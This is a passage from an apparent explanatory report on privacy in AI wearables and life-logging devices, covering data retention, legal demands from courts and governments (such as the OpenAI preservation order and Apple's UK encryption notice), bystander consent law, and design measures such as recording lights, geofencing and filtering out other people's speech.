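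Nobody has proved these allegations in court, and Meta says it will fight them. It may have a reasonable defence, because its terms state that review of a user's interactions with AI "can be automated or manual". Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, said that Meta's legal liability was unclear for this reason.

But few people read such terms, and a slogan about control gives a very different impression. A designer can avoid the dispute by asking permission for human review on a separate screen during setup, with "no" as the default and every feature still available to people who refuse.

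### The regulators' inquiries

In early March, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Meta to ask how it processes, stores and reviews data from the glasses. Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation. The EU has not formally recognised Kenya's privacy law as equivalent to its own, so companies need extra legal safeguards to send Europeans' data there.

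In late October, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta which images it uses to train AI and whether people can have data about them deleted. They argued that keeping intimate pictures for AI development prolongs the risk that someone will misuse them (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*). They gave Meta until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

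European law already restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) on 13 October. The EDPB tells companies that decide how to use the data not to rely on wearers to meet the companies' own legal duties. It also says that any new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data. If a wearer supplies a picture of a menu to have it translated, training a model on the diners in the background is a different purpose.

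The rules may soon loosen. Soares reports that EU member states back changes that would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI. The changes would also drop an unconditional right to object, so people might have to justify their objections while the company carried on. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to stop sales of the glasses and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December.

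### Voice recordings kept for up to a year

Under its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta by default stores recordings and transcripts of what people say to the assistant for up to a year to improve its products. "Trained reviewers" can listen to the recordings after Meta changes the pitch of the voice. The change in pitch makes a speaker harder to recognise but does not change the words. The recordings also include any background sound.

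Meta also keeps recordings that its glasses make when they are activated by accident. It deletes these within 90 days of detecting the mistake, so if it took six months to notice one, it could keep that recording for about nine months. If it never noticed, the ordinary one-year limit would apply.

Wearers can delete recordings sooner, and Meta promises not to use them for improvement after that. It doesn't say that it removes what its models have already learned from them.

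The same notice describes a better arrangement for an older product, Ray-Ban Stories. Owners can choose whether to store voice recordings, and voice commands work either way. With storage off, Meta deletes each recording as soon as it has processed the command, and reviewers never hear it. But turning storage off doesn't delete earlier recordings, which Meta keeps for up to a year unless the owner removes them. An app should offer to delete those recordings when the owner turns storage off.

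### The 2023 penalty over children's Alexa recordings

US authorities have penalised Amazon over children's Alexa recordings. In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused the company of keeping the recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked Amazon to delete them. They also alleged that when parents did ask, Amazon failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million but denied breaking the law. The settlement also required it to delete children's inactive accounts and barred it from creating or improving products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

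The planted-sentence test should catch the alleged fault with the transcripts. A team that checked only whether the audio had been deleted would have missed it.

### When the company is sold or closes

When a company that stores life logs is sold, its customers may have to accept new terms or can lose the service. Meta bought Limitless, which made a pendant that recorded conversations, in December 2025. Limitless stopped selling the pendant, dropped its subscription fees and promised to support existing customers for at least another year, which has now passed. Customers had to accept new terms to keep using the service, but they could export or delete their data. Limitless also withdrew the service from some regions, including the EU and the UK.

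Humane, by contrast, said it would permanently delete the remaining customer data when it shut down its AI Pin service. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of the company for $116 million, and Humane told owners that their Pins would stop working ten days later. It switched off the servers on 28 February. Owners who missed the deadline could lose their photos and notes, along with most uses of a device that had cost hundreds of dollars.

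Deletion kept a new owner from reading Humane customers' data, but the customers lost their records. Limitless customers kept the service but had to decide whether to trust Meta with their data. Both groups had to choose quickly, and a wearer who was ill or travelling could easily have missed the chance.

A short retention period limits how much data a buyer can receive. If a customer has 20 conversations a day for two years, a service that keeps all its summaries would hand over 14,600 of them, while one that deletes them after seven days would hand over 140.

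A company can also prepare for its own sale or failure while it is still financially healthy. It can let customers export their logs at any time in a format that other software can open. Its terms can require a buyer to delete the data of anyone who doesn't actively accept the new owner. The company should give customers at least 90 days' notice, because ten days is too short for a record of several years.

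### The case for keeping more

The best argument for long retention is that a life log is meant to help the wearer remember. Someone with a failing memory might reasonably want to keep everything. If the log is kept on the phone with an end-to-end encrypted backup, the wearer can keep it for years without the company being able to read it. Each year of records adds to the risk from a partner or thief who gets access to the log, and the wearer is the right person to weigh that risk.

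To improve the product, however, engineers do need recordings they can hear. Meta argues that reviewers help its software understand regional dialects and accents, and can check whether the glasses played the next song when asked. This is a fair point, because a speech recogniser that nobody tests on Glaswegian speakers will probably work badly for them.

But engineers don't need everybody's recordings for this. Suppose a team wants to measure an error rate of around 5% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. It needs:

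1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² ≈ 7,300 recordings

A few hundred volunteers could supply that many for each accent. Training a recogniser takes far more data than testing one, and volunteers may differ from other customers, so the company might have to pay people from groups that rarely volunteer. That would cost more than using what customers have already said, which is presumably one reason to store recordings by default.

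Accidental activations are harder to study with volunteers because nobody can plan them. The phone could keep the recording from each suspected activation for a day and let the wearer listen before deciding whether to send it. If someone else's voice is on the recording, the wearer should ask that person before sending it.

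## Planning for demands from courts, police and governments

When designers choose where to store a life log, they also choose who will receive a legal demand for it. Suppose two people argue about unpaid rent at a bus stop, one of them is attacked that evening, and the police learn that somebody nearby was wearing an AI pendant. If the pendant's maker stores readable transcripts, the police can serve the company with a legal demand, and the wearer may never hear about it. If the only copy is on the wearer's phone, the police need the phone and a way to unlock it, and the wearer will almost certainly notice.

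### What US investigators need to get cloud data

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets most of the rules for getting customers' data from online services. Investigators have to justify a demand more fully as the data becomes more revealing:

| Demand | What investigators must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | The records may be relevant to an investigation; usually no judge checks first | Name, address, payment details, log-in times and internet addresses |
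| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the account, such as when the pendant uploaded each file and how large it was |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Transcripts, summaries and stored audio |

As written, the Act lets investigators get some stored content without a warrant. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that police need a warrant to read a customer's emails, and large providers have insisted on one for content ever since.

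End-to-end encryption doesn't hide the records in the middle row, so investigators don't need a warrant to learn when and roughly how much a wearer talked.

Police can also send the company a letter telling it to preserve an account's existing data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and they can renew it for another 90. No judge has to approve the letter. If a service deletes transcripts after seven days and the letter arrives on day six, the bus-stop conversation will still be there when the warrant comes.

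When police use a warrant, the US Stored Communications Act doesn't require them to notify the customer, and a judge can forbid the company from doing so. Storing the data abroad does little to help, because the 2018 CLOUD Act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls even if the server is in Frankfurt.

Private litigants have a harder time because the Stored Communications Act generally stops a provider from giving them the content of a customer's communications. In a divorce case, for example, the spouse's lawyers have to ask the customer for it. But Congress wrote the law with email and rented computers in mind, and it may not cover every maker of an AI wearable. Part of its protection applies only if the provider is allowed to access the data solely to store or process it for the customer. In 2024 a California appeals court decided that Snap and Meta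 fell outside the Act because they also used customers' content for their own business, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling. A company that trains models on its customers' transcripts might therefore weaken the transcripts' legal protection.

Investigators may also want to listen live. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled against an order that made the operator of an in-car emergency system help the FBI listen to conversations in a car, mainly because the eavesdropping had disabled the emergency service. A pendant that streams audio to a server could keep working for its owner while the police listened, so its maker might not win on that ground.

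### Chatrie and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court created an exception called the *third-party doctrine*. The Court held that people who give information to a bank or telephone company take the risk that the company will pass it to the police. If courts applied the doctrine literally to a cloud life log, the wearer would have almost no constitutional protection.

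The Court began to limit the doctrine for digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone locations from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The Court ruled that this was a search because the records were revealing and people can hardly avoid creating them.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court went further. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia, so they got a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to search its Location History records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

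On 29 June 2026, the Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) counts the decision as 6–3. The majority reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so using an app can't mean giving up constitutional protection. It compared Location History to a personal journal, and to the emails, photos and calendars that people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

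A life log resembles a journal even more than a list of map coordinates does. A log that records time and place every minute also makes 960 location records in a sixteen-hour day, compared with about 720 a day for Location History. So US police should now expect to need a warrant for a wearer's cloud log, although the Court hasn't ruled on transcripts from a wearable.

Police can still get a warrant for the log despite the decision. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. The answer matters for always-on devices because police could make a similar request for speech, such as every transcript recorded near the bus stop between five and six o'clock. Dana probably couldn't challenge such a search, because US courts generally let people challenge only searches that invade their own privacy, and Dana's words are in somebody else's log.

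Police used geofence warrants to have Google search everyone's Location History for a suspect. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants. Police can still seek the phone of a person they already suspect. For a company worried about mass requests, Google's change is probably the best argument for local storage.

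### Searching and unlocking a phone

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they seize during an arrest. But customs officers at the border can look through a traveller's phone without a warrant.

Police who have a warrant to search a locked phone still need a way to open it. They can try forensic tools or try to make the owner unlock it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, and US courts disagree about whether unlocking a phone is testimony.

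The argument over passcodes is whether an order makes the suspect reveal something the police don't already know. The highest courts of Pennsylvania, Indiana and Utah have sided with suspects who refused to give up a passcode or unlock a phone. The highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois have allowed such orders, reasoning that entering the passcode tells the police nothing new if they can already show that the suspect knows it.

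Fingerprints and faces usually get less protection, because many courts treat them as physical evidence, like blood samples, rather than as testimony. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California found no Fifth Amendment violation when police used a parolee's thumb to open a phone. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result in January 2025, reasoning that a suspect who opened a phone on an agent's order had in effect told the agents that he could open it.

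A life-log app that accepts only a face or fingerprint keeps out a partner who knows the phone's passcode, but in much of the United States it may be easier for police to open. Requiring both a fingerprint and a separate passphrase for the log would protect against both the partner and the police, but it would be somewhat less convenient, and the wearer might forget the passphrase.

The Fifth Amendment often will not help a wearer anyway, because it covers only self-incrimination and a life log mostly contains what other people said. The wearer at the bus stop was a witness with nothing incriminating to hide, and a court can order a witness to hand over relevant notes.

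### The rules in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, authorities in one member state can send an order directly to a service provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for transcripts needs a judge's approval and must generally concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that police need permission from a court or another independent body before they look at data on a phone, except in urgent cases.

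EU countries have their own rules on passcodes, and in France refusing to reveal one can be a crime. UK law is also stricter with suspects than US law. With the right authorisation, UK police can serve a notice requiring someone to reveal a key or make encrypted data readable. Refusal can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. A strong passphrase may therefore protect a London wearer's log from police only if the wearer is willing to risk prison.

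### How a court suspended ChatGPT's deletion promise

OpenAI promises ChatGPT users that it will permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days. In 2025 a court made the company stop removing them for most of its customers, who weren't involved in the lawsuit and had no say in the decision.

The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their articles, and they worried that this evidence would be lost when chats were deleted. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

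OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but Wang refused within days. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that Wang thought it too early to weigh the order's burden against its usefulness. OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

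That inference is plausible for a few users, but people also delete chats about their health, marriages and jobs, and the order covered those too. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected products as ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and its ordinary service for developers. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

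Both sides eventually agreed to wind the order down, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume deleting new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving output from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named.

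On 22 October OpenAI said it was still storing data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The data goes back that far presumably because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day period when Wang issued the order.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million chats from its ordinary records, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The copyright case was still waiting for a ruling in November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

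An order like this would have a much larger effect on a life log with short retention. The service in the earlier example keeps 20 conversations a day for seven days, so it normally holds 140 per wearer. Wang's order stopped deletion for 136 days. In that time the service would have added 2,720 conversations, for a total of 2,860, about 20 times the number the wearer agreed to.

A court can order a company to save data that it normally holds only briefly. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start saving visitor data that had existed only in its servers' temporary memory. A court can get much less from a company if processing happens on the phone and the company never receives readable data.

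### The UK's demand over Advanced Data Protection

Governments can also try to stop a company from offering encryption it can't undo. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a *technical capability notice*, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The authorities still need separate permission to get a particular person's data. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that companies are not allowed to reveal that they have received a notice.

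In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the UK had used this power to demand access to anything that any Apple user in the world stored in iCloud. Within weeks, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK. This setting keeps most iCloud encryption keys on users' devices. Apple says the change affects ten kinds of data, including device backups, iCloud Drive, Photos, Notes and Voice Memos. Another 15 kinds, such as passwords and health data, are still end-to-end encrypted by default.

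US politicians objected strongly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that the UK had issued a new order in September, apparently aimed only at British users. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, write that the tribunal dismissed Apple's original challenge because circumstances had changed. They add that Apple brought another in July 2026.

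Throughout this time the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The judges found that adversaries could already find elsewhere anything they would learn from the confirmation. They did not decide whether the notice is lawful or publish its contents. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

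As of 21 November, new users in the UK still couldn't turn on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple can't turn it off for existing users, so they will have to do it themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had not set a deadline for this.

A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". The government is right that end-to-end encryption makes a warrant served on Apple nearly useless. But searching one home doesn't weaken the locks on everyone else's, whereas without Advanced Data Protection, an intruder or rogue employee could read the backups of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. Police can still seize a suspect's phone and, in the UK, demand the passcode. At the full hearing, Apple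 will argue that the law doesn't let the government regulate a company's security features at all, and that this notice interferes with people's privacy more than its aim requires.

In the UK, Apple now holds the keys to files that a life-log app stores using only iCloud's own protection, and most wearers can't change that. An app that encrypts the log itself avoids this, although its maker could also receive a government notice. The maker should decide early whether it would respond by withdrawing a feature, as Apple did, or by leaving the country, because it may be unable to explain the choice to customers at the time.

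### Apple's claim that no recording exists

Apple says Siri Recap leaves "no recording to share, forward, or produce if requested by any party". If the watch and phone delete the audio as Apple describes, the claim is true of the audio, and no court can make Apple hand it over.

Lawyers and police rarely need a recording if they can get written notes. Siri Recap's summaries are stored on the wearer's devices, and any that the wearer saves don't expire. Apple doesn't have the keys to the synced copies, so a demand for those copies would go to the wearer. In a US civil case, a court can order the wearer to produce the summaries, just as it could a paper diary.

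The wearer can copy a summary from the Siri app, where Apple can't read it, into other apps, including Apple's Notes. Apple holds the keys to Notes by default, so it may then be able to read the summary and have to hand it over. The wearer can prevent this with Advanced Data Protection, unless they are in the UK and hadn't already turned it on.

The summaries may also be poor evidence, because they can contain mistakes and don't label speakers. A note such as "Agreed to pay £900 by Friday" might not show which of the two strangers agreed. Apple's statement accurately describes what the company can produce, but a wearer who hears "no recording exists" could easily conclude, wrongly, that there is nothing to hand over.

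### Preparing before a demand arrives

Before it receives its first court order, a company should build and test a way to stop deletion for one account, or for one day of one account's data. Otherwise, it may find that its software can stop deletion only for every customer at once. Knowing each customer's country also helps, since the 2025 agreement let OpenAI stop holding data from Europe while it kept data from elsewhere.

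The company can publish a policy saying that it requires a warrant for transcripts, tells customers about demands unless a court forbids it, and reports how many demands it receives. Its deletion promise should include a clearly visible exception for legal orders. OpenAI's policy had an exception for data it must keep "for legal or security reasons", but a customer who taps "delete" is unlikely to have read it.

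Wearers also need a way to stop deletion. In the United States, someone who expects to be involved in a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, and a judge may penalise them if the app deletes it on schedule. The app should let them preserve the relevant days without keeping everything else.

### Who has to hand over what

The table assumes that the authorities have the right legal order and that the encryption works as designed.

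| Where the data is and who has the keys | What the company has to hand over | What the wearer has to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Company's servers, company's keys | Transcripts, summaries, any stored audio and account records | Any copies in the app, but investigators may not need to ask |
| Company's servers, wearer's keys | Encrypted files, plus upload times and sizes | The readable log, if a court can compel them to produce or unlock it |
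| Attested cloud processing that stores nothing | Account records, but no past conversations | Whatever the phone has saved |
| Wearer's phone only | Account and purchase records | The log, or the phone and perhaps its passcode or a fingerprint |
| Phone, with a backup whose keys the backup provider holds | The backup provider has to hand over the log, even if the app's maker has nothing | The log on the phone |
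| Summary exported to another app | That app's provider has to hand over the summary if it can read it | The summary |
| Deleted everywhere before any demand or duty to keep it | Nothing except account records | Nothing, though a court can still ask what they remember |

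## Protecting people near the wearer

Encryption, local processing and short retention protect a life log from outsiders, but they don't protect people nearby from the wearer. The wearer can still search the record of what those people said, quote from it or show it to a friend.

Recording also affects people before anyone reads the log. Dana might not mention the hospital at all after learning that a colleague's watch may be listening, but can't make that choice without knowing about the watch. Storing the log on a phone instead of a server solves neither problem.

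### What Siri Recap picked up in a café and at home

The most detailed public account of this problem is *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026), by a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media. Cox describes installing Apple's test software and wearing an Apple Watch Series 12 all Thanksgiving weekend, with Siri Recap set to run all day.

The following Monday, Cox chatted with a barista, who had no idea that the watch was listening. About ten minutes later, the watch and the phone showed a summary that included the barista's method for buying a new video game cheaply. Cox then sat in a corner and typed while the barista talked to other customers. The watch summarised those conversations too, including some details Cox hadn't consciously heard. Its notes covered people's holiday plans, what a group of friends did while drunk, and the city where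 somebody's girlfriend's family lived.

At home, the watch captured Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. The partner said "Oh Jesus" on seeing the summary of the therapy session, which included specifics of what was said.

Cox contrasts these results with Apple's statement that Siri Recap gives priority to conversations the wearer takes part in. But that priority doesn't apply when the wearer is typing silently. Apple also says the feature summarises whatever conversation is "most audible to you", such as a lecture in a quiet room. In a café, that may well be the barista's conversation. So the watch may have been working as Apple designed it, even though a customer who read Apple's description would expect it to leave strangers out.

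Apple's filters might not catch a therapy session either. Its list of content that summaries should omit includes financial data, government identity numbers and language that promotes self-harm, but not health information.

Cox's test shows that an ordinary setting can produce a readable summary of somebody else's therapy. It doesn't show how often the watch's filter fails, because Cox didn't count the nearby conversations that the watch ignored. The test also had only one tester, who used unfinished software for a few days with recording set to run all day. A wearer who turned Siri Recap on only for meetings would capture far fewer strangers.

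### Recording and consent in US states

Federal law and most US states let someone record a private conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the wearer. About a dozen states require everyone to agree, at least for some conversations. *State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that New Hampshire is one of them. California and Washington are others.

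"One-party consent" is easy to misread as permission to record anything within earshot. The one party has to be part of the conversation, so the wearer can't consent on behalf of two strangers. The likely position for three of the conversations above is:

| Conversation | One-party state | All-party state |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer and Dana at the bus stop | Lawful, because the wearer agrees | Dana has to agree if the conversation counts as private |
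| Two strangers arguing loudly nearby | Neither agreed, but people who shout in public may have no legal expectation of privacy | Much the same |
| A partner's therapy session in the next room | Probably unlawful if the wearer captured it on purpose | Probably unlawful if the wearer captured it on purpose |

Apple says that its watch features make no recordings. The blogger Dr. Drang, whom Tsai quotes, asks whether a transcription isn't "a type of saving". The answer may not matter under the federal Wiretap Act, which defines interception as the "acquisition" of a conversation's contents with a device and doesn't require saved audio. Contents include any information about the conversation's substance or meaning, which a summary of a therapy session plainly conveys.

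Apple could reply that an isolated part of the chip processes and deletes the sound, so nobody hears it. That argument is stronger for Apple than for the wearer, who reads the resulting text. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit over Google's AI transcription of customer service calls to proceed, partly because Google could have used the calls for its own purposes. Apple has designed Siri Recap so that Apple can't use the conversations it picks up in this way. No court has yet decided how these laws apply to a watch that listens all day and keeps only notes.

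State laws differ in wording. Washington's refers to devices designed to "record or transmit" private conversations. It treats people as having consented if someone announces the recording to everyone first and the recording includes the announcement. A device that keeps no audio would have difficulty meeting the last condition.

AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) concludes that owners bear the burden of complying with the law. In California, a person whose confidential conversation is illegally recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation, so a wearer who recorded three such conversations with colleagues without telling them could owe $15,000. Dr. Drang suggests that Apple should cover its customers' legal costs. Apple advises wearers to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive", but leaves the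 decision to them.

*State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) reports that New Hampshire's Department of Justice is reviewing the features and has contacted Apple. The state hasn't accused Apple of breaking the law. When asked, the Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's didn't respond. A campaigner from the consumer group Public Citizen also brought up the watch at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

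### The household exemption in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply when a person uses data in a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption normally covers a paper diary or an address book, even though both contain other people's details. Makers of life-logging devices might hope that it also covers their customers.

The EU's highest court read the exemption narrowly in the *Ryneš* case (2014), decided under an earlier law with the same wording. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under his roof after attacks on his family and house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The camera overwrote old footage when the disk was full, and Ryneš couldn't watch it live. After somebody broke a window, the footage helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The court held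 that using a camera that covers even part of a public space was not a purely household activity.

A pendant worn to the bus stop covers far more public space than Ryneš's camera did. If the same reasoning applies, the wearer may need a legal justification for recording and may have to tell the people nearby. The court accepted that protecting one's family and property can be such a justification. A wearer could make a similar argument for a memory aid, but it would be harder to justify recording strangers that way.

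*Ryneš* involved a fixed security camera, and a court might see brief notes on the wearer's own conversations as closer to a diary. In any case, the exemption covers only the individual, so a company that processes the recordings on its servers still has to follow the GDPR.

Apple isn't offering Siri Recap or Live Rewind in the EU at first. This may have little to do with bystanders, since both features need the new version of Siri, which Apple is also holding back there.

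### Voiceprints and faceprints

A recording of a face or voice usually counts legally as biometric data only when software measures the face or voice to recognise the person. Under the GDPR, a company that does this generally needs the person's explicit consent or one of a few other legal justifications.

Illinois requires written permission before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under this law over a feature that recognised people in photos.

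Processing data on the device can change who is legally responsible for it. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court threw out a claim about Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because the data stayed on users' own devices, under their control. By the same logic, the maker of smart glasses that recognise faces entirely on the phone might escape liability. The wearer's phone would still hold data about the bystander's face, and the bystander might have to sue the wearer instead.

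### The bystanders' claims against Meta

The first plaintiffs in the lawsuit over Meta's smart glasses had bought them. On 31 August 2026, they added plaintiffs who had never owned the glasses but say wearers recorded them without their knowledge. In the amended complaint, quoted by Hong, the plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data".

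Under this argument, consent to being photographed is separate from consent to how the photo is used, though a recording light combines the two. Someone who sees the light and smiles has arguably agreed to a photo, but the light doesn't indicate that Meta may use the picture to train AI or that a contractor may look at it.

Meta disputes the claims, which are unproven in court, and says many other companies work the same way. Its best defence against its customers is probably its terms of use, but it can't use that defence against bystanders, who never accepted them.

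### Lights and chimes

The simplest engineering measure is to tell people when a device is recording. In Wang and colleagues' survey on camera glasses, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought the usual small light was adequate. Many said people overlook it, can't see it in bright surroundings, don't know what it means, or can't rely on it because the wearer can cover it.

Sound was the most popular addition, supported by 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers, but people liked it less when they discussed it in detail. In a second study, the team interviewed ten pairs, each with one owner of camera glasses and one researcher or designer. Participants rated twelve privacy measures on seven-point scales, using descriptions and mock-ups rather than working devices. One owner called a loud announcement when taking photos "so awkward".

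An improved light used a ring with different colours for video, AI use and live streaming. The owners rated its effectiveness 5.7 out of 7, while the researchers rated it only 3.9. With ten people in each group, the exact scores don't mean much, but the difference makes sense because a light reassures the wearer of the glasses more than it protects anybody else. One owner recognised the limits of any warning, asking, "I know, but can I stop it?"

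Live Rewind plays a chime, even when the watch is on silent, and shows an animation on the watch's display. The chime sounds when the wearer asks for the text, up to 15 seconds after the words were spoken. A person nearby therefore learns from the chime that the wearer has retrieved a remark, but too late to avoid making it.

*Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Siri Recap notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops, but gives people nearby no cue. A chime every time the device heard speech would be too disruptive, and people would soon ignore a light that was always on. A spoken announcement at the start of a meeting would work better for planned conversations, but it wouldn't help strangers standing near the wearer in a queue.

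The problem gets worse as cameras move into smaller devices. Kim and colleagues rate their own camera earbuds "Low" for signalling to bystanders, below smart glasses and headsets. They estimate that manufacturers ship about 340 million pairs of earbuds a year, compared with about 2 million smart glasses. If one pair in a hundred had cameras, manufacturers would ship more camera earbuds than smart glasses.

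### Pausing by place or schedule

A device can also stop recording automatically where people most expect privacy. Wang and colleagues call this geofencing, and it got the highest protection scores of the twelve measures, 6.8 from the researchers and 6.0 from the owners. Between 60% and 70% of participants chose it for places such as gyms and changing rooms. Some participants saw devices with mandatory restrictions as "deliberately crippled products", while others wanted recording to stop automatically wherever people undress.

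Geofencing depends on the device's location, but satellite positioning can't distinguish one floor of a building from another, so it might place a wearer in the café below a clinic instead of in the clinic. Checking the location constantly also drains the battery. No list of sensitive places would have protected Cox's partner, who was at home.

Siri Recap lets wearers choose when and where it records, such as "only at work" or "never at night". These settings suit the wearer's needs. Recording only from nine to five halves the recording time in a sixteen-hour day, but it doesn't benefit colleagues, who may find it hardest to object. In the survey, about 35% of bystanders said they would passively accept recording in a professional setting, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere.

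Apple also pauses summaries while the wearer listens through paired headphones or uses noise cancellation. Both are good signs that the wearer isn't taking part in a nearby conversation. To protect bystanders, a designer could add default pauses in hospitals, schools and places of worship, and require the wearer to switch them off one at a time.

### Keeping only the wearer's voice

The software can start by filtering speech by loudness, which doesn't require it to recognise anybody. In the open air, sound falls by about 6 decibels every time the distance doubles. If a watch is 40 centimetres from the wearer's mouth and everyone speaks equally loudly, a companion 80 centimetres from the watch will sound 6 decibels quieter than the wearer, and strangers 3.2 metres away will sound 18 decibels quieter. A threshold between those two levels would keep the companion's speech and drop the strangers'.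 But a shout is about 20 decibels louder than ordinary speech, so strangers who are shouting could reach the watch as loudly as the wearer does.

A stricter filter would learn to recognize the wearer's voice and delete everyone else's speech. If Dana explained that she was going into hospital and the wearer replied, "I'll feed the cat from the fourteenth," the log would keep only the reply. It would preserve the wearer's promises but lose most of what other people told them, which is much of the reason to have a life log. Some of what others said would still be recorded because people repeat what they hear, as when the wearer asks Dana, "So you're in hospital that week?"

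The filter would also make mistakes. Suppose the wearer speaks a third of the 54,000 words a day in the earlier example. If the filter wrongly keeps 2% of the remaining 36,000, the log gains 720 words from other people every day, or nearly five minutes of talk.

A simpler rule would be to discard any conversation in which the wearer hasn't spoken for, say, two minutes, because the wearer's recent speech is a much better sign of participation than the loudness of the room. This would probably have removed most of what the café's customers said while Cox was typing. It would also have removed the therapy session if Cox was silent. It would remove lectures too, which Apple wants Siri Recap to cover, but a student could start those recordings by hand.

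### Removing speaker labels

Siri Recap doesn't label speakers, which gives strangers some protection because the wearer usually can't connect a remark to a person unless somebody says a name.

Leaving out labels does little to protect people the wearer knows. The partner could recognise the session from Cox's summary without a label. Missing labels can also lead the wearer to attribute a stranger's remark to a friend.

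### Blurring faces

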